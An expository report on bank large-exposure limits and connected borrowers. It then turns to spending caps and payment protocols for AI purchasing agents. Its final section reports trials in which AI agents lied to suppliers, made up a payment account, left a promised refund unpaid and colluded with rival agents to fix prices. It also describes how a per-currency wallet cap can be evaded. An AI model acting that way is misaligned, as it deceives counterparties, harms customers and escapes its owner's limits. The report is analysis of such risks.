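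The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 1187/2014* (2014) justifies the same threshold by noting that reaching the cap would take at least 100 holdings of that size. It requires a bank to check at least once a month whether a fund's holdings have changed. If the fund invests in another fund, the bank must look through that one too.

The Basel Committee had first proposed that a bank must trace every holding in a vehicle if any single one exceeded 1% of the vehicle's value. In the example, that threshold would have been 6, so the bank would have had to identify all 22 firms. Industry groups complained in a joint letter that the look-through requirements were unnecessarily complex (ISDA, 2013).

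The final threshold saves work without leaving larger amounts untraced than the proposal would have. Under the proposal, a bank could have had up to 250 in a fund of small holdings, and 1% of 250 is 2.5, the same as the final threshold.

Securitisations need an extra step because their investors do not share losses equally. Suppose a vehicle holds loans of 100, including one of 30 to firm R. It has sold junior bonds of 20, which take the first losses, and senior bonds of 80, and the bank owns half of the senior bonds. If R alone defaulted and repaid nothing, the junior bonds would absorb 20 and the bank would lose 5, half of the remaining 10. But the bank must record an exposure to R of 15, half of the whole loan. The European Commission reasons that in the worst case the junior bonds may disappear very quickly, leaving nothing to protect the senior ones.

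### The unknown client

If the bank cannot find out what the fund holds, it must assign all 60 to the "unknown client", a single imaginary counterparty. Everything the bank cannot trace, in any vehicle, counts as exposure to this same client, and the cap of 250 applies to the total. The Basel text makes an exception only for a vehicle in which the bank has invested 2.5 or less.

This gives banks a reason to find out who is behind their investments. Suppose the bank has put 60 into each of five funds that disclose nothing. Its exposure to the unknown client is 300, which breaches the cap. If it could trace the money, it might find that it has no more than 5 at risk with any one firm, which is within the cap. The Committee admitted that assuming a single borrower behind every untraceable investment would often be unrealistic, but it could not identify a viable alternative.

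Sometimes a bank knows the size of each holding in a fund but not who owes the debt. Portugal's central bank asked about a bank with Tier 1 capital of €1,000 million and €300 million invested in such a fund, split across 100 holdings of €1 million each and four of €50 million each. The EBA's *Transaction with underlying assets* (2023) answers that the bank should assign the four large holdings to the unknown client and the rest to the fund. That gives exposures of €200 million and €100 million, both within the cap of €250 million.

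The table below shows how the bank's exposures depend on what it knows about the fund that holds P and Q. The column for P includes the direct loan of 235.

| What the bank knows about the fund | P | Q | The fund | Unknown client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and sizes of holdings | 255 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Sizes only | 235 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Nothing | 235 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Only the first row contains a breach, although the bank has made the same investments in all three cases, so a bank close to its cap with P is better off not knowing what the fund holds. At the extreme, it could lend 250 to P and hold another 250 that P also owes but that counts as exposure to the unknown client. It would comply with the cap and could still lose half of its Tier 1 capital if P failed.

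The Committee considered a harsher rule that would have closed this gap. The bank would have added the untraced amount to each of its existing large exposures, so P would have stood at 295. But a bank with eight loans of 200 to unrelated firms would have breached the cap eight times because of one untraceable investment of 60, even though it could lose that 60 only once. The Committee rejected the idea as too conservative.

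That was a reasonable choice as long as supervisors check that banks really try to trace their money. The EBA says a bank must always be able to prove it has not avoided looking through an investment in order to hide a breach. This will be hard to enforce, because a supervisor would need to know what the bank could have found out.

EU law also has an exception for funds whose mandate rules out any connection with the bank's other exposures. The bank may then count even large untraced holdings as exposures to the fund itself. A fund limited to Chilean mines might qualify if the bank has no other exposures linked to them.

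Banks have no such pool for direct loans, so a bank that misses a connection between two borrowers counts them separately. A similar pool might suit an AI agent that buys from sellers it cannot identify.

### Many small stakes in the same borrower

The bank applies the 0.25% threshold to each vehicle separately. Suppose it has lent 235 to P and also invests in seven funds, each of which adds 2.4 of exposure to P. None of these exposures reaches the threshold of 2.5, so the bank does not have to look through the funds to P. But its total exposure to P is 251.8, which is over the cap. The European Commission's point about needing 100 holdings to reach the cap is reassuring only if the bank has no other exposure to the borrower.

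Clause LEX30.46 of the Basel standard is meant to stop banks from exploiting this. A bank that does not look through must be able to show that it was not trying to get around the rules, for example by making several small investments in vehicles with identical assets.

The clause is about the bank's motives, so a bank that reached 251.8 by accident would apparently comply. But the bank has the burden of proof, and it will need a good explanation if it bought seven overlapping funds while its loan to P was close to the cap.

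The American rule, the eCFR's *Investments in and exposures to securitization vehicles, investment funds*, uses the same 0.25% threshold and also has a single unknown counterparty, but it contains no such clause. The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel large exposures regulations* (2023) judged the omission immaterial. The Federal Reserve Board can ask banks for information about possible avoidance, and another American provision treats a transaction as an exposure to whoever receives or benefits from the money.

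### Managers, sponsors and sellers of protection

An investor in a fund can lose money even if every borrower pays, for instance if the fund's manager steals the payments. Banks must therefore identify third parties whose role in an investment vehicle could cause losses. The Basel standard calls such a party an "additional risk factor" and gives as examples the fund manager, the company that originated the loans, and firms that promise the vehicle cash or sell it protection against defaults.

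Suppose the example bank has invested 90 in each of three funds. Each fund holds hundreds of small loans, and no borrower appears in more than one fund. After looking through, the bank has three separate exposures of 90. But if one manager runs all three funds and could defraud their investors, the bank must treat them as connected, and the total of 270 breaches the cap. This is consistent with the general approach to grouping because a manager is a party, unlike the frost in the apple growers example.

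The bank may still treat the funds as separate if the manager cannot access the money. The standard gives the example of funds whose assets must by law be held in custody by a different company.

Now suppose the bank has also lent 40 to the manager. According to the Basel Committee, the bank may not need to add this loan to the 270, because fraud in the funds would not necessarily stop the manager from repaying its own debts. The loan goes bad if the manager is insolvent, which is a different risk from fraud in the funds.

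That distinction is sound in principle but less reliable after a fraud comes to light. Clients usually leave and sue, and a management company that depends on fees may not survive. The standard leaves the decision to case-by-case assessment, and a cautious bank would probably include the loan.

A seller of credit protection is a clearer case. Suppose the bank has invested 80 in a vehicle that relies on an insurer to cover defaults on all its assets, and has also lent the insurer 190. The insurer's default could cause losses on both, so the bank must add them, for a total of 270.

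If a vehicle depends on several third parties, the bank assigns the full investment to each of them, just as it counts the caterer's loan in two groups in the earlier example.

EU and American rules are more specific about which third parties matter. In the EU, a vehicle creates no additional exposure if its structure is designed to prevent the manager or anyone else from diverting payments, and if nobody is obliged to pay investors more than the assets pay, or to pay them before the assets do. A UCITS, the standard EU retail fund, automatically meets the first condition.

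In the United States, a third party counts only if it is contractually obliged to provide credit or liquidity support and its distress would reduce the value of the bank's investment. A manager who merely has access to the money therefore does not count.

### First Brands

First Brands, an American maker of car parts, filed for bankruptcy in September 2025 with $11.6 billion of liabilities, according to court documents cited in a wire report carried by the radio station WKZO. It raised some of its cash by selling invoices. When it sold parts to a retailer on credit, a fund could buy the unpaid invoice and become entitled to the retailer's payment. First Brands still handled the payments and was supposed to pass them on to the fund.

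One buyer was Point Bonita Capital, a fund business within the investment bank Jefferies. Jefferies (2025) disclosed that Point Bonita had about $715 million in these invoices, almost all of them owed by Walmart and four car-parts retailers. First Brands passed the money on in full and on time for almost six years, but on 15 September 2025 it stopped passing it on promptly. Advisers to First Brands then investigated whether it had sold some invoices more than once. Bloomberg Law's *Jefferies Fund Sued by Investors Over First Brands Collapse* (2026) reported that federal prosecutors indicted the company's founder in January 2026 in a case involving an alleged multibillion-dollar fraud.

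On paper, the invoices were debts of large retailers that had not failed. Whether they also counted as exposures to First Brands made a great difference to a fund run by O'Connor, an investment firm owned by UBS. Swissinfo's *UBS fund holds 30% exposure linked to First Brands*, a republished Financial Times report, gives the fund's figures:

- 9.1% of its assets depended directly on First Brands, through invoices that First Brands itself had to pay.
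- 21.4% depended on it indirectly, through invoices that its customers had to pay.

The fund had told investors that no position would exceed 20%. O'Connor divided the indirect part among the customers, so it reported no breach, and UBS said the fund had complied with all its restrictions. If O'Connor had treated First Brands as a risk common to all the invoices, the position would have been 30.5%.

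Dividing the invoices among the customers accounted for the risk that a retailer would not pay, but not for the risk that First Brands had sold the same invoice twice or kept the money. The fund also bought its invoices through Raistone, a financing platform that got 70% to 80% of its revenue from First Brands. Under the Basel standard, a bank would have to examine whether two companies with that much shared business were connected.

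O'Connor had set out the fund's 20% ceiling in documents for investors, and the bank limits did not govern it. By November 2025, UBS was liquidating the two O'Connor funds of this kind, according to Bloomberg Law's *UBS Winds Down O’Connor Funds in Sign of First Brands Strain* (2025).

Western Alliance, a regional American bank, was one step further away from First Brands. It had made a loan that, according to Jefferies (2026), was secured only by First Brands invoices and gave the bank no claim on anything else. In March 2026 Western Alliance (2026) wrote off the remaining $126.4 million and sued Jefferies for breach of contract and fraud. According to CeFPro Connect, Jefferies executives replied that the bank had lent only to a special purpose vehicle that held the invoices, never to Jefferies. The two sides were therefore disputing in court who the bank's counterparty was.

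The American single-counterparty limits, including their look-through rule, did not apply to Western Alliance. They cover only groups with assets of at least $100 billion, and Western Alliance had just over $90 billion. It was subject only to the older lending limits for individual American banks.

The loan would not have come close to the Basel cap of 25% of Tier 1 capital either. Before a payment in January 2026, the bank was still owed about $168.5 million, or 2.4% of its $7.0 billion of common equity, the main component of Tier 1 capital. The loss hurt the bank but did not threaten it, so the case is not evidence that the cap would have failed.

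It does show the limits of looking through. A bank that applied only the Basel standard's look-through rule to such a loan would have recorded exposures to Walmart and the other retailers, none of which caused the loss. Under the standard's rule on additional risk factors, the bank would have identified First Brands, which had originated the invoices and controlled the payments. The EU regulation would probably have led to the same result, because First Brands was able to divert the money. Under the American rule, even a bank large enough to be covered could have left First Brands out, unless the company had also promised to support the vehicle.

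## Who must find the connections, and how well do they do it?

The bank that makes the loans must also work out which of its borrowers are connected, add up its exposures to each group and report the totals. Its supervisor can question the grouping, but has to start from what the bank reports. The bank knows its customers best, so it makes sense to give it this job. But it also has a conflict of interest, because every connection it finds may reduce the amount it can lend.

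### What a bank has to look for

The EU's binding regulation sets out the criteria for a connection, but only the guidelines that the European Banking Authority (EBA) shortened in 2026 require banks to search for connections. Banks and national supervisors must make every effort to follow such guidelines, but a supervisor can decline if it gives its reasons. By March 2021, every national supervisor in the EU had told the EBA that it complied with the guidelines.

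The EBA expects a bank to identify all control relationships among its clients, however small the loans. The bank must also take reasonable steps to investigate possible economic dependence, using readily available information. It should do this when it grants a loan, at each periodic review, and before substantially increasing a loan.

Much of the useful information is what loan officers and relationship managers learn from dealing with customers. The guidelines call this "soft information", and it does not appear in accounts or share registers. An officer who visits the workshop may hear that all its seats go to one car maker. If a different officer looks after the car maker, the two must share what they know for the bank to see the connection.

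Banks must also use outside information, such as press reports. If a bank learns, perhaps from a public register, that another bank has grouped the same clients, it must take that into account.

The bank should collect information on every party in a chain, including those that are not its clients. The EBA accepts that this will sometimes fail. In the earlier chain, the chemicals firm depended on a foam maker, which depended on a seat maker. A bank that lends to the chemicals firm and the seat maker may never learn that they are linked if the foam maker uses another bank.

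### What changes at 5% of Tier 1 capital

No bank can study every customer in depth, so the rules require more work on the largest exposures, those above 5% of Tier 1 capital (50 for the example bank). For these, the EBA expects extensive research, including into companies that are not clients. Under the Basel and American rules, a bank must assess dependence only above this threshold.

| | Control | Economic dependence |
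|---|---|---|
| Basel | Assess at any size | Assess above 5% |
| EU | Identify at any size | Investigate at any size, with extensive research above 5% |
| US | Count affiliates together at any size; apply the 25% voting test and the board test above 5% | Assess above 5% |

Pozdyshev and colleagues explain that an exposure too small to count as large may still be part of a large one. Two exposures of just over 5% add up to more than the 10% at which a bank must report.

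If no member of a group owes the example bank more than 50, the group needs at least six members to exceed the cap of 250. Any group of five or fewer that exceeds the cap must therefore include at least one borrower owing more than 50, whose links the bank has to assess.

Larger groups can escape the Basel and American tests for dependence. Eight suppliers that depend on the same car maker might each owe a bank 40, for a total of 320, and none of these loans would trigger either test. An EU bank would still have to take reasonable steps to find the link. But it should also match its efforts to the size of the exposure, and the guidelines do not specify how much work a loan of 40 deserves.

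In the EU, a banking group may have to apply the threshold at more than one level. Suppose a group with Tier 1 capital of 1,000 includes a small bank with Tier 1 capital of 200. A loan of 20 by the small bank is 10% of its own capital and 2% of the group's. The small bank has to research the borrower thoroughly, even though the loan would not require this at group level.

The Federal Reserve Board's figure of about 20 exposures a year crossing the threshold covers the American banks classed as globally systemically important. There were eight of these banks when the Board published its rule, so each averaged two or three such exposures a year. The count is approximate because the data were based on a slightly different definition of exposure from the one in the final rule.

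The Board used this figure to show that the tests would not burden banks much. But the data cover exposures to individual counterparties, so they don't measure how many groups of smaller, linked borrowers would exceed the cap if their exposures were combined.

The banks had also asked the Board to require only a reasonable inquiry, meaning good-faith checks on how a counterparty relates to others. They wanted the tests to apply only within one category of counterparty, so that a bank would never have to group a person with a company. The final text, *Aggregation of exposures to more than one counterparty due to economic interdependence*, includes neither proposal. The Board was more lenient about investment funds, where a bank may rely in good faith on the most recent information available.

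The EU's approach is safer in principle, since a bank cannot ignore a possible dependence just because the loans are small. But the American approach is easier to enforce, because a supervisor can list the exposures above 5% and ask to see an assessment of each.

### Who has to prove what

Once a link meets one of the criteria, the bank has to group the borrowers unless it can show they are not a single risk. The European Commission requires "adequate evidence" of this, but its regulation, unlike the American rule, does not require advance approval.

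Pozdyshev and colleagues describe how supervisors usually handle a request to keep borrowers separate:

1. The bank submits its case. The Basel standard does not prescribe what evidence it must include.
2. The supervisor gathers its own information, such as a chart of who owns whom, and compares it with the bank's regular reports.
3. The two sides meet, and the supervisor questions the bank about how it reached its conclusion.
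4. A senior panel or committee decides, often after the bank has had a chance to argue its case.
5. The supervisor gives its decision and reasons in a formal letter. The bank can appeal, but appeals are relatively rare.

Most approvals come with conditions and a time limit. A bank may have to apply again every year, or have its auditors confirm that nothing has changed. Supervisors usually have no deadline for deciding, so they can take as long as a complicated case requires, or never decide.

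The main weakness is at the first step, because the bank chooses the evidence. A bank that wants to count its loans to the landlord and the tenant separately could submit figures showing that similar buildings found new tenants within three months. If those figures come only from good years, the supervisor has to notice and ask for figures from bad years too.

The EU regulation also has a narrow rule for unclear cases. Under its preamble, a bank that does not know which category a connection belongs to should assume a single risk. For example, if a restaurant brand can veto a franchisee's choice of managers and also supplies all its food, the bank does not have to decide whether this is control or dependence before grouping the two.

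If the bank is unsure whether the franchisee could survive without the brand, the burden of proof is on the bank, and it must group them unless it can show that the franchisee would cope. If it only suspects that two clients have the same hidden owner, neither rule requires it to group them, but it has to investigate. If it takes reasonable steps and finds nothing, it may count them separately.

The burden of proof falls only on a bank that has found a link between borrowers. Suppose two banks, each with a cap of 250, have each lent 140 to the landlord and 130 to its tenant. The first bank asks for a list of tenants, discovers the link, and must either cut its lending by 20 or argue its case before a supervisor. The second never asks, so it reports two separate exposures, each within the cap, and nothing happens to it unless somebody else notices the link.

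Penalties could correct this. Pozdyshev and colleagues found that supervisors often respond more harshly to a breach they discover themselves than to one the bank reports. They may fine the bank or demand new senior managers, but they may hesitate while the bank still meets its minimum capital and liquidity requirements.

The size of the fine matters less than the chance of having to pay it. Kazakhstan can fine a bank up to 1% of the exposures behind repeated breaches, or 2.7 on loans of 270. Suppose the excess lending of 20 earns the bank 2% a year after costs, or 0.4. The expected fine exceeds that profit only if the bank has more than about a 15% chance of paying it in a given year.

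### What supervisors know about banks' groupings

The best evidence on how banks apply the rules comes from interviews that Pozdyshev and colleagues held with ten authorities between November 2022 and January 2023. Five of the authorities were European, two were American, and the others were from Japan, South Africa and Kazakhstan.

Some of them described specific cases in which one bank treated certain counterparties as connected and other banks did not. The study attributes such differences to banks' own policies and rules for adding up risk. The EBA had already warned in its guidelines that banks with different information or economic judgement may reach different results about the same clients, and that supervisors may accept or challenge these differences.

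Accepting disagreements between banks about which borrowers are connected is reasonable when the evidence is finely balanced. But whether a workshop depends on a car maker has nothing to do with which bank is asking, except in the rare case where the bank itself links them. If two banks disagree about the same borrowers at the same time, one of them is probably either overstating its risk or missing a connection.

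Most of the authorities said they had limited capacity to challenge a bank's groupings. A large bank combines a huge number of exposures, including guarantees and promises to lend, and the supervisor does not see the small indirect ones unless it asks. In some countries the regular report contains little more than each counterparty's name and the size of the exposure, so a supervisor could not tell from it that the landlord and the tenant are connected.

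Some authorities collect more than the 20 largest exposures that Basel requires. The Federal Reserve asks for the 50 largest, and EU banks must report every exposure above €300 million. The longer lists help supervisors spot names that might belong together, but supervisors still have to find out whether they do.

Supervisors do most of their detailed checking during visits to the bank, where they may recalculate a sample of its largest exposures. Pozdyshev and colleagues conclude that no agency has enough staff and expertise to do this regularly for every exposure at every bank, and that supervisors seldom discover a breach on their own. Most of the authorities also said that reported breaches were rare, but this offers little reassurance because supervisors get most of their information from the banks.

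Supervisors cannot check everything, so some are working out where to look first. An exposure just below the cap is one warning sign, because the bank may have arranged its figures to stay under it. Another is a sector dominated by a few very large firms and their service providers, all borrowing from the same few banks. Some authorities also examine every new large exposure banks report.

The interviews show that banks disagree over how to group borrowers and that supervisors often cannot tell who is right. The study gives no error rate for the banks' groupings, and it relies on supervisors' accounts rather than the banks' own files.

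The EBA's evidence is more limited but consistent with this. While drafting the EU regulation, the EBA asked supervisors and industry representatives about their experience with the 2017 guidelines. It had postponed the draft from June 2020 to December 2022, partly to give banks time to gain that experience. Most respondents found control easier to establish than economic dependence, which often requires expert judgement and is therefore hard to automate. They also welcomed the 5% threshold.

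Both supervisors and industry thought the guidelines were clear enough to turn into binding rules. Banks can still reach different results, because they can all understand that a supplier is connected to a customer it cannot replace, yet disagree about whether a particular supplier could find another customer in time.

### Different rules in different countries

Sometimes a bank misses a connection because its national rules don't require it to look for one. The Basel Committee found such a gap when it assessed India's rules in 2018 and 2019. The large-exposure rules that the Reserve Bank of India issued in December 2016 had no test for economic dependence. An Indian bank could have lent to a car maker and all its captive suppliers and counted each one separately, unless control linked them.

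The assessors considered the test a key part of the standard. After discussing it with them and analysing its own data, the Reserve Bank added the test for exposures above 5% of capital, effective from April 2020. The Basel Committee graded the rules "compliant", its highest grade, in July 2019, nine months before banks had to apply the new test.

Such a grade is evidence about a country's rules, not about what its banks do. The assessors compared the Indian text with the Basel text and used data from 11 large banks to judge whether the differences mattered. They did not assess how well the Reserve Bank supervises its banks. Pozdyshev led that assessment while at the Russian central bank, and his later interviews covered much of what it left out.

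Countries also differ in how they treat state-owned firms. Under the Basel standard, a bank should group a state oil producer with the pipeline company that carries its oil and the refinery that buys it if the three firms depend on each other. Pozdyshev and colleagues report that banks do not always do this. Some countries treat lending to any state-owned firm as lending to the government, which exempts the loans from the cap.

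South Africa and the EU also differ on a bank's loans to companies in its own corporate group. Where the accounts do not consolidate these companies, South Africa applies the limit to each of them separately, while the EU adds them together if they are connected. Loans of 100 to each of three connected companies could therefore be within the cap in South Africa but breach it in the EU. The Basel standard does not cover lending within a group, so neither approach violates it.

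### What went wrong in three cases

A bank can fail to recognise that several borrowers form a single risk because the definition of connected counterparties is too narrow, because the bank lacks information, or because it does not apply the definition to what it knows.

Wyelands, the small lender whose owner also controlled the GFG businesses, failed to apply the rule on connected counterparties properly. The rule's definition was adequate, since the Prudential Regulation Authority found the breaches by applying the existing rule. The bank also had good reason to investigate, because its own files linked many of the loans to purchases from the same GFG business.

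Pozdyshev and colleagues suggest why this is a particular danger when borrowers have ties to the bank's owner. Such borrowers can influence the bank's decision to lend, and their loans may bypass its normal checks. The Basel limit does not explicitly address this, because it covers links between borrowers, not links between a borrower and the bank. At Wyelands, the people responsible for finding the connections worked for the man whose businesses benefited from the lending. The public finding came in 2023, more than five years after the first of the loans.

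The O'Connor fund that bought First Brands invoices had enough information to recognise First Brands as a common risk, but its definition counted most of the invoices only as exposures to the customers that owed the money. The fund was not subject to the bank limits, but a bank could make the same mistake if it considered only who owes the money and not who handles it on the way.

None of Archegos's banks could see its positions with the others. No grouping rule would have fixed this, because Archegos was a single client. Credit Suisse also ignored information it did have. According to Pozdyshev and colleagues, it failed to act when Archegos persistently exceeded its limits, and did not hold enough collateral against the positions.

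A better list of criteria might have helped O'Connor, but it would not have helped at Wyelands, where someone independent of the owner needed to apply the existing list. The banks that dealt with Archegos needed a way to learn about each other's positions.

### Could software find the connections?

The EBA's 2017 guidelines warn that banks will rarely be able to automate the search for economic dependence. Banks can now search far more of their own files, because AI models can read contracts, accounts and loan officers' notes that earlier programs could not use. But no program can find a supply contract that the bank does not have.

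Finding control links is easier to automate, because share registers and consolidated accounts record much of this information in a standard form. A program can follow a chain of majority stakes through dozens of companies more reliably than a person can, but it will still miss an owner who uses a front man.

Even an accurate program would produce many false alarms, because very few pairs of borrowers are connected. Suppose a bank has 10,000 business borrowers, which make 49,995,000 pairs, and 5,000 of those pairs are linked. A program that detects 90% of the linked pairs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would produce the following results.

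| | All 10,000 borrowers | Only pairs that include one of the 20 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs to check | 49,995,000 | about 199,800 |
| Real links found | 4,500 | about 18 |
| False alarms | about 49,990 | about 200 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 8% | about 8% |

The last column assumes that the largest borrowers have as many links as the others. They probably have more, since big companies have many suppliers, so the program would do somewhat better there.

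About 11 of every 12 flags are wrong in both columns. But a small team could examine the 218 pairs in one column in a few weeks, but not the 54,000-plus in the other. This is a good argument for a size threshold, even with much better software than banks had when regulators chose 5%. With a threshold, though, the team would never look at a group made up entirely of borrowers below it.

Supervisors, unlike banks, can compare reports from several banks. Only a few of the ten authorities had tools that assessed reported exposures and detected breaches automatically, but several countries were considering or developing them. The simplest such tool is a cross-check. If two banks report P and Q as a group and a third reports them separately, the supervisor asks the third bank why. This check requires no knowledge of P's business, but it cannot find a link that every bank has missed.

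Pozdyshev and colleagues also suggest a supervisory database of connected groups. One bank may know that the seat maker depends on the car maker, and another may know that the foam maker depends on the seat maker. By combining their reports, a supervisor could find a chain that neither bank had seen.

The database would have to record who depends on whom, not just which names belong together. Otherwise, if one bank reported the caterer with the hospital company and another reported it with the college, a program might wrongly merge all three into one group.

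## What is a cap on an AI agent meant to prevent, and how are such caps drawn today?

A bank's large-exposure limit guards only against a borrower's failure, but an AI agent that buys things for a company can cost it money even if every seller is financially sound. Whoever sets the agent's cap has to decide which kinds of loss it is meant to limit, because each calls for a different sum.

Suppose a company's AI agent orders its supplies. The agent may commit up to $25,000 to any one counterparty and must ask a manager before going above that. An order counts towards the $25,000 from when the agent places it until the company has received and paid for the goods.

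### Four losses, four different sums

A company's loss is most like a bank's when a seller fails after taking the company's money. If the agent pays $20,000 in advance and goods worth $8,000 have arrived, the company has $12,000 at risk. If the agent instead pays a month after delivery, the company has no money at risk from the seller's failure, because the seller is giving it credit. To measure this risk, the company should add up what it has paid for but not yet received from all the sellers that would probably fail together.

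The company may also become dependent on one supplier. Suppose the agent moves all its packaging orders to the cheapest seller, which takes payment on delivery and never has more than $5,000 of orders open. If that seller closes, the company cannot ship anything until it finds another. A company that ships $30,000 of goods a day and needs ten working days to replace the seller would have $300,000 of sales delayed or lost. A useful measure of this risk would cover how much of each essential input comes from one source and how long it would take to replace that source.

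A third danger is that the company commits to paying more than it can afford. The agent might rent machines from 20 unconnected firms, each for a year at $2,000 a month. Each contract comes to $24,000, just within the cap, but together they cost $40,000 a month. If the company can spare only $30,000 a month, it will run short even though no counterparty has failed. It needs to add up everything it owes each month and compare the total with its cash.

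Finally, the agent's acts may add up to a harm that no single deal would cause. Before a heatwave, the agent might reserve every refrigerated truck in a region by paying each of 60 hauliers a refundable $50 deposit. The deposits total $3,000, and a hospital can no longer move its vaccines. Someone would have to count the trucks reserved, rather than the money spent, to foresee this harm.

The $25,000 cap per counterparty is a reasonable guard against the first of these losses. It limits dependence only roughly, because a cheap part can stop an expensive production line, and it does little about the other two.

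Another difference from banking is that the agent itself may be the weak point, because it can misread a price or be deceived even when the seller is solvent. A cap per counterparty limits the loss from one such mistake, but an agent that repeats the mistake with every seller can lose up to $25,000 each time.

### What agents have promised when running a business

The best-known trials come from the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents in business. In the spring of 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop began with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

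The largest drop came when the agent bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Employees also talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. No supplier failed in any of these cases. Discounts and gifts are commitments because they use up the principal's resources, but they do not appear as payments. A limit on the agent's card would have applied only to the purchase of the cubes.

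In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran the shop and did better. An employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The agent favored the deal until someone pointed out that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. It also offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Both the contract and the job would have bound the shop before any money moved.

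That phase also tested a rule much like "ask above the limit". A second AI agent acted as the shop's chief executive and decided on requests to treat customers leniently. It approved about eight times as many as it refused. Requiring an agent to ask for approval protects the principal only if the approver is harder to persuade than the agent.

Agents have made more worrying commitments in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a Claude model ran a simulated vending machine business for a year and turned $500 into about $8,000 on average. It falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them, and it promised a customer a refund that it never paid. In a version with competing machines, it persuaded the rival agents to fix prices. That agreement meant higher prices for every customer, but no spending limit would have stopped it because the agent spent nothing to make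 it.

Later models have replaced all of these, so the sums are weak evidence of how much today's agents would lose. The kinds of promise are more useful evidence. Existing caps measure payments, and most of the bad promises were not payments.

### Limits on a single purchase

The simplest caps apply to one purchase at a time. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe built the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets an agent pay a merchant without free access to the customer's card details. The protocol's *Delegate payment* requires each payment to have an "allowance" with a maximum amount, a currency, an expiry time, one merchant and one checkout session. It lists the reason for the allowance as "one_time", as does the *Delegated payment spec* from Adyen, a payment processor with its own version of the same rules. According to the protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the merchant receives a token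 that works once.

This is a tight limit on a single deal, since a dishonest merchant cannot charge twice or pass the token to someone else. But the allowance has no field for earlier purchases. The purchasing agent could place ten orders of $20,000 with the same seller, each under its own allowance, and commit $200,000. To enforce the $25,000 cap, the company would have to keep its own running total.

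Visa's scheme also starts from the individual purchase. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce* (2025) dates the pilot release to September 2025. Under the *Agentic Commerce Platform Developer Guide* from Cybersource, Visa's payment platform, the agent registers what it intends to buy, pays with a coded stand-in for the customer's card number, and then reports the transaction to Cybersource. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reported that Visa released a new version of its wallet for agents in November 2026. Verifying an agent lets the seller know who is paying, but it doesn't show the company who owns the seller.

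Mastercard's *Agentic commerce framework* describes passing the retailer a limit on the agent's transaction and the period for which the customer's permission is valid. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a newer and more general scheme, is a draft standard for proving what a customer authorised. In its example, a customer tells an agent to buy a tennis racket and some balls for under $300 from one named shop. Software checks the amount and the merchant, but details such as brand and colour are only for information. Permission for an agent to act alone lasts from 24 hours to 30 days. A separate draft posted with the IETF, the internet standards body, lists budgets and repeat payments among the scheme's constraints, so the scheme can limit more than a single purchase.

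A limit on how much an agent may spend does not restrict whom it may pay. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent accepts a cheaper quote from another supplier, it stays within the card's limit but exceeds its authority. Companies already apply stricter checks to outgoing payments than a card limit. In a survey that PYMNTS cites, 57% of chief financial officers required two approvals or a confirming call.

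### Running totals, and who keeps them

In April 2026, a new version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) added payments with no human present, such as buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale (Nawrocki, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, 2026). The customer signs a set of conditions called a "mandate", and the agent may then pay on its own as long as it meets them.

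The conditions in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include a range for each payment, a list of permitted payees, a window of dates, and how often the agent may pay. There is also a budget for repeated payments under the same mandate. If the budget is B and the agent has already made payments a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, it may make a further payment a only if

a + (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) ≤ B.

With a budget of $1,000 and payments so far of $700, the agent can spend another $300, whoever receives it.

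Spending is totalled per mandate, not per agent or customer. A company that signs three mandates with budgets of $10,000 each has authorised $30,000, and the budget condition does not limit the combined amount. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, one shopping agent could in principle pass a mandate to another, but the current specification does not cover this. Anyone who wants several agents to share one budget must arrange it separately.

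A running total also needs someone who sees every payment. *Cross-Merchant Budget Enforcement*, a proposed addition to AP2's sample code, gives the example of an agent with a $100 budget that spends $60 at each of two merchants. Each merchant, like each of Archegos's banks, sees only its own records. It finds no earlier spending and accepts the purchase, so the agent spends $120 in total.

The proposed remedy is a single ledger that both merchants consult before accepting payment:

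1. The first merchant asks for $60. The ledger sets that amount aside at once, leaving $40.
2. The second merchant asks for $60, and the ledger refuses.
3. If the first payment goes through, the ledger makes the deduction final. If it fails, the $60 becomes available again.

Checking the balance and setting the money aside have to be one operation. If they were separate, two merchants could both see $100 available and both go ahead.

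The problem may be smaller than the example suggests. Under AP2's specification, the firm that supplies the card credentials is responsible for checking payment limits, as is the card network where there is one. If all the agent's payments go through one such firm, that firm can track the total, but the gap would return if the agent paid through two providers.

### Agent wallets

Some companies sell wallets that hold money for an agent and apply the owner's limits before paying. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase offers a cap on each payment, a cap on total spending over a rolling period, and lists of permitted payees and currencies. The cap on total spending covers only one digital currency, because the software counts in each currency's smallest units and cannot add amounts in different currencies. If the owner caps one currency but does not forbid the others, the agent can get around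 the cap by spending in another currency.

Dakota, a payments company, offers the wallet whose limits are closest to the purchasing agent's cap. According to Dakota's *Get a mandate's remaining budget (BETA)*, an owner can set a cap for each payee and another for the agent as a whole, by day, week or month, or for the life of the permission. Payments that the agent has scheduled but not yet made are subtracted from the remaining budget, so a $6,000 payment due next month reduces next month's budget by $6,000. This measures the agent's commitments better than a record of past spending would, but it omits a lease that nobody has entered as scheduled payments.

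When an owner changes an agent's limits under Dakota's *Amend a mandate*, past spending counts toward the new limit. If an agent has spent $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit and the owner raises the limit to $20,000, the agent has $11,000 left. Before, the owner had to cancel the old permission and create a new one, which gave the agent a fresh budget.

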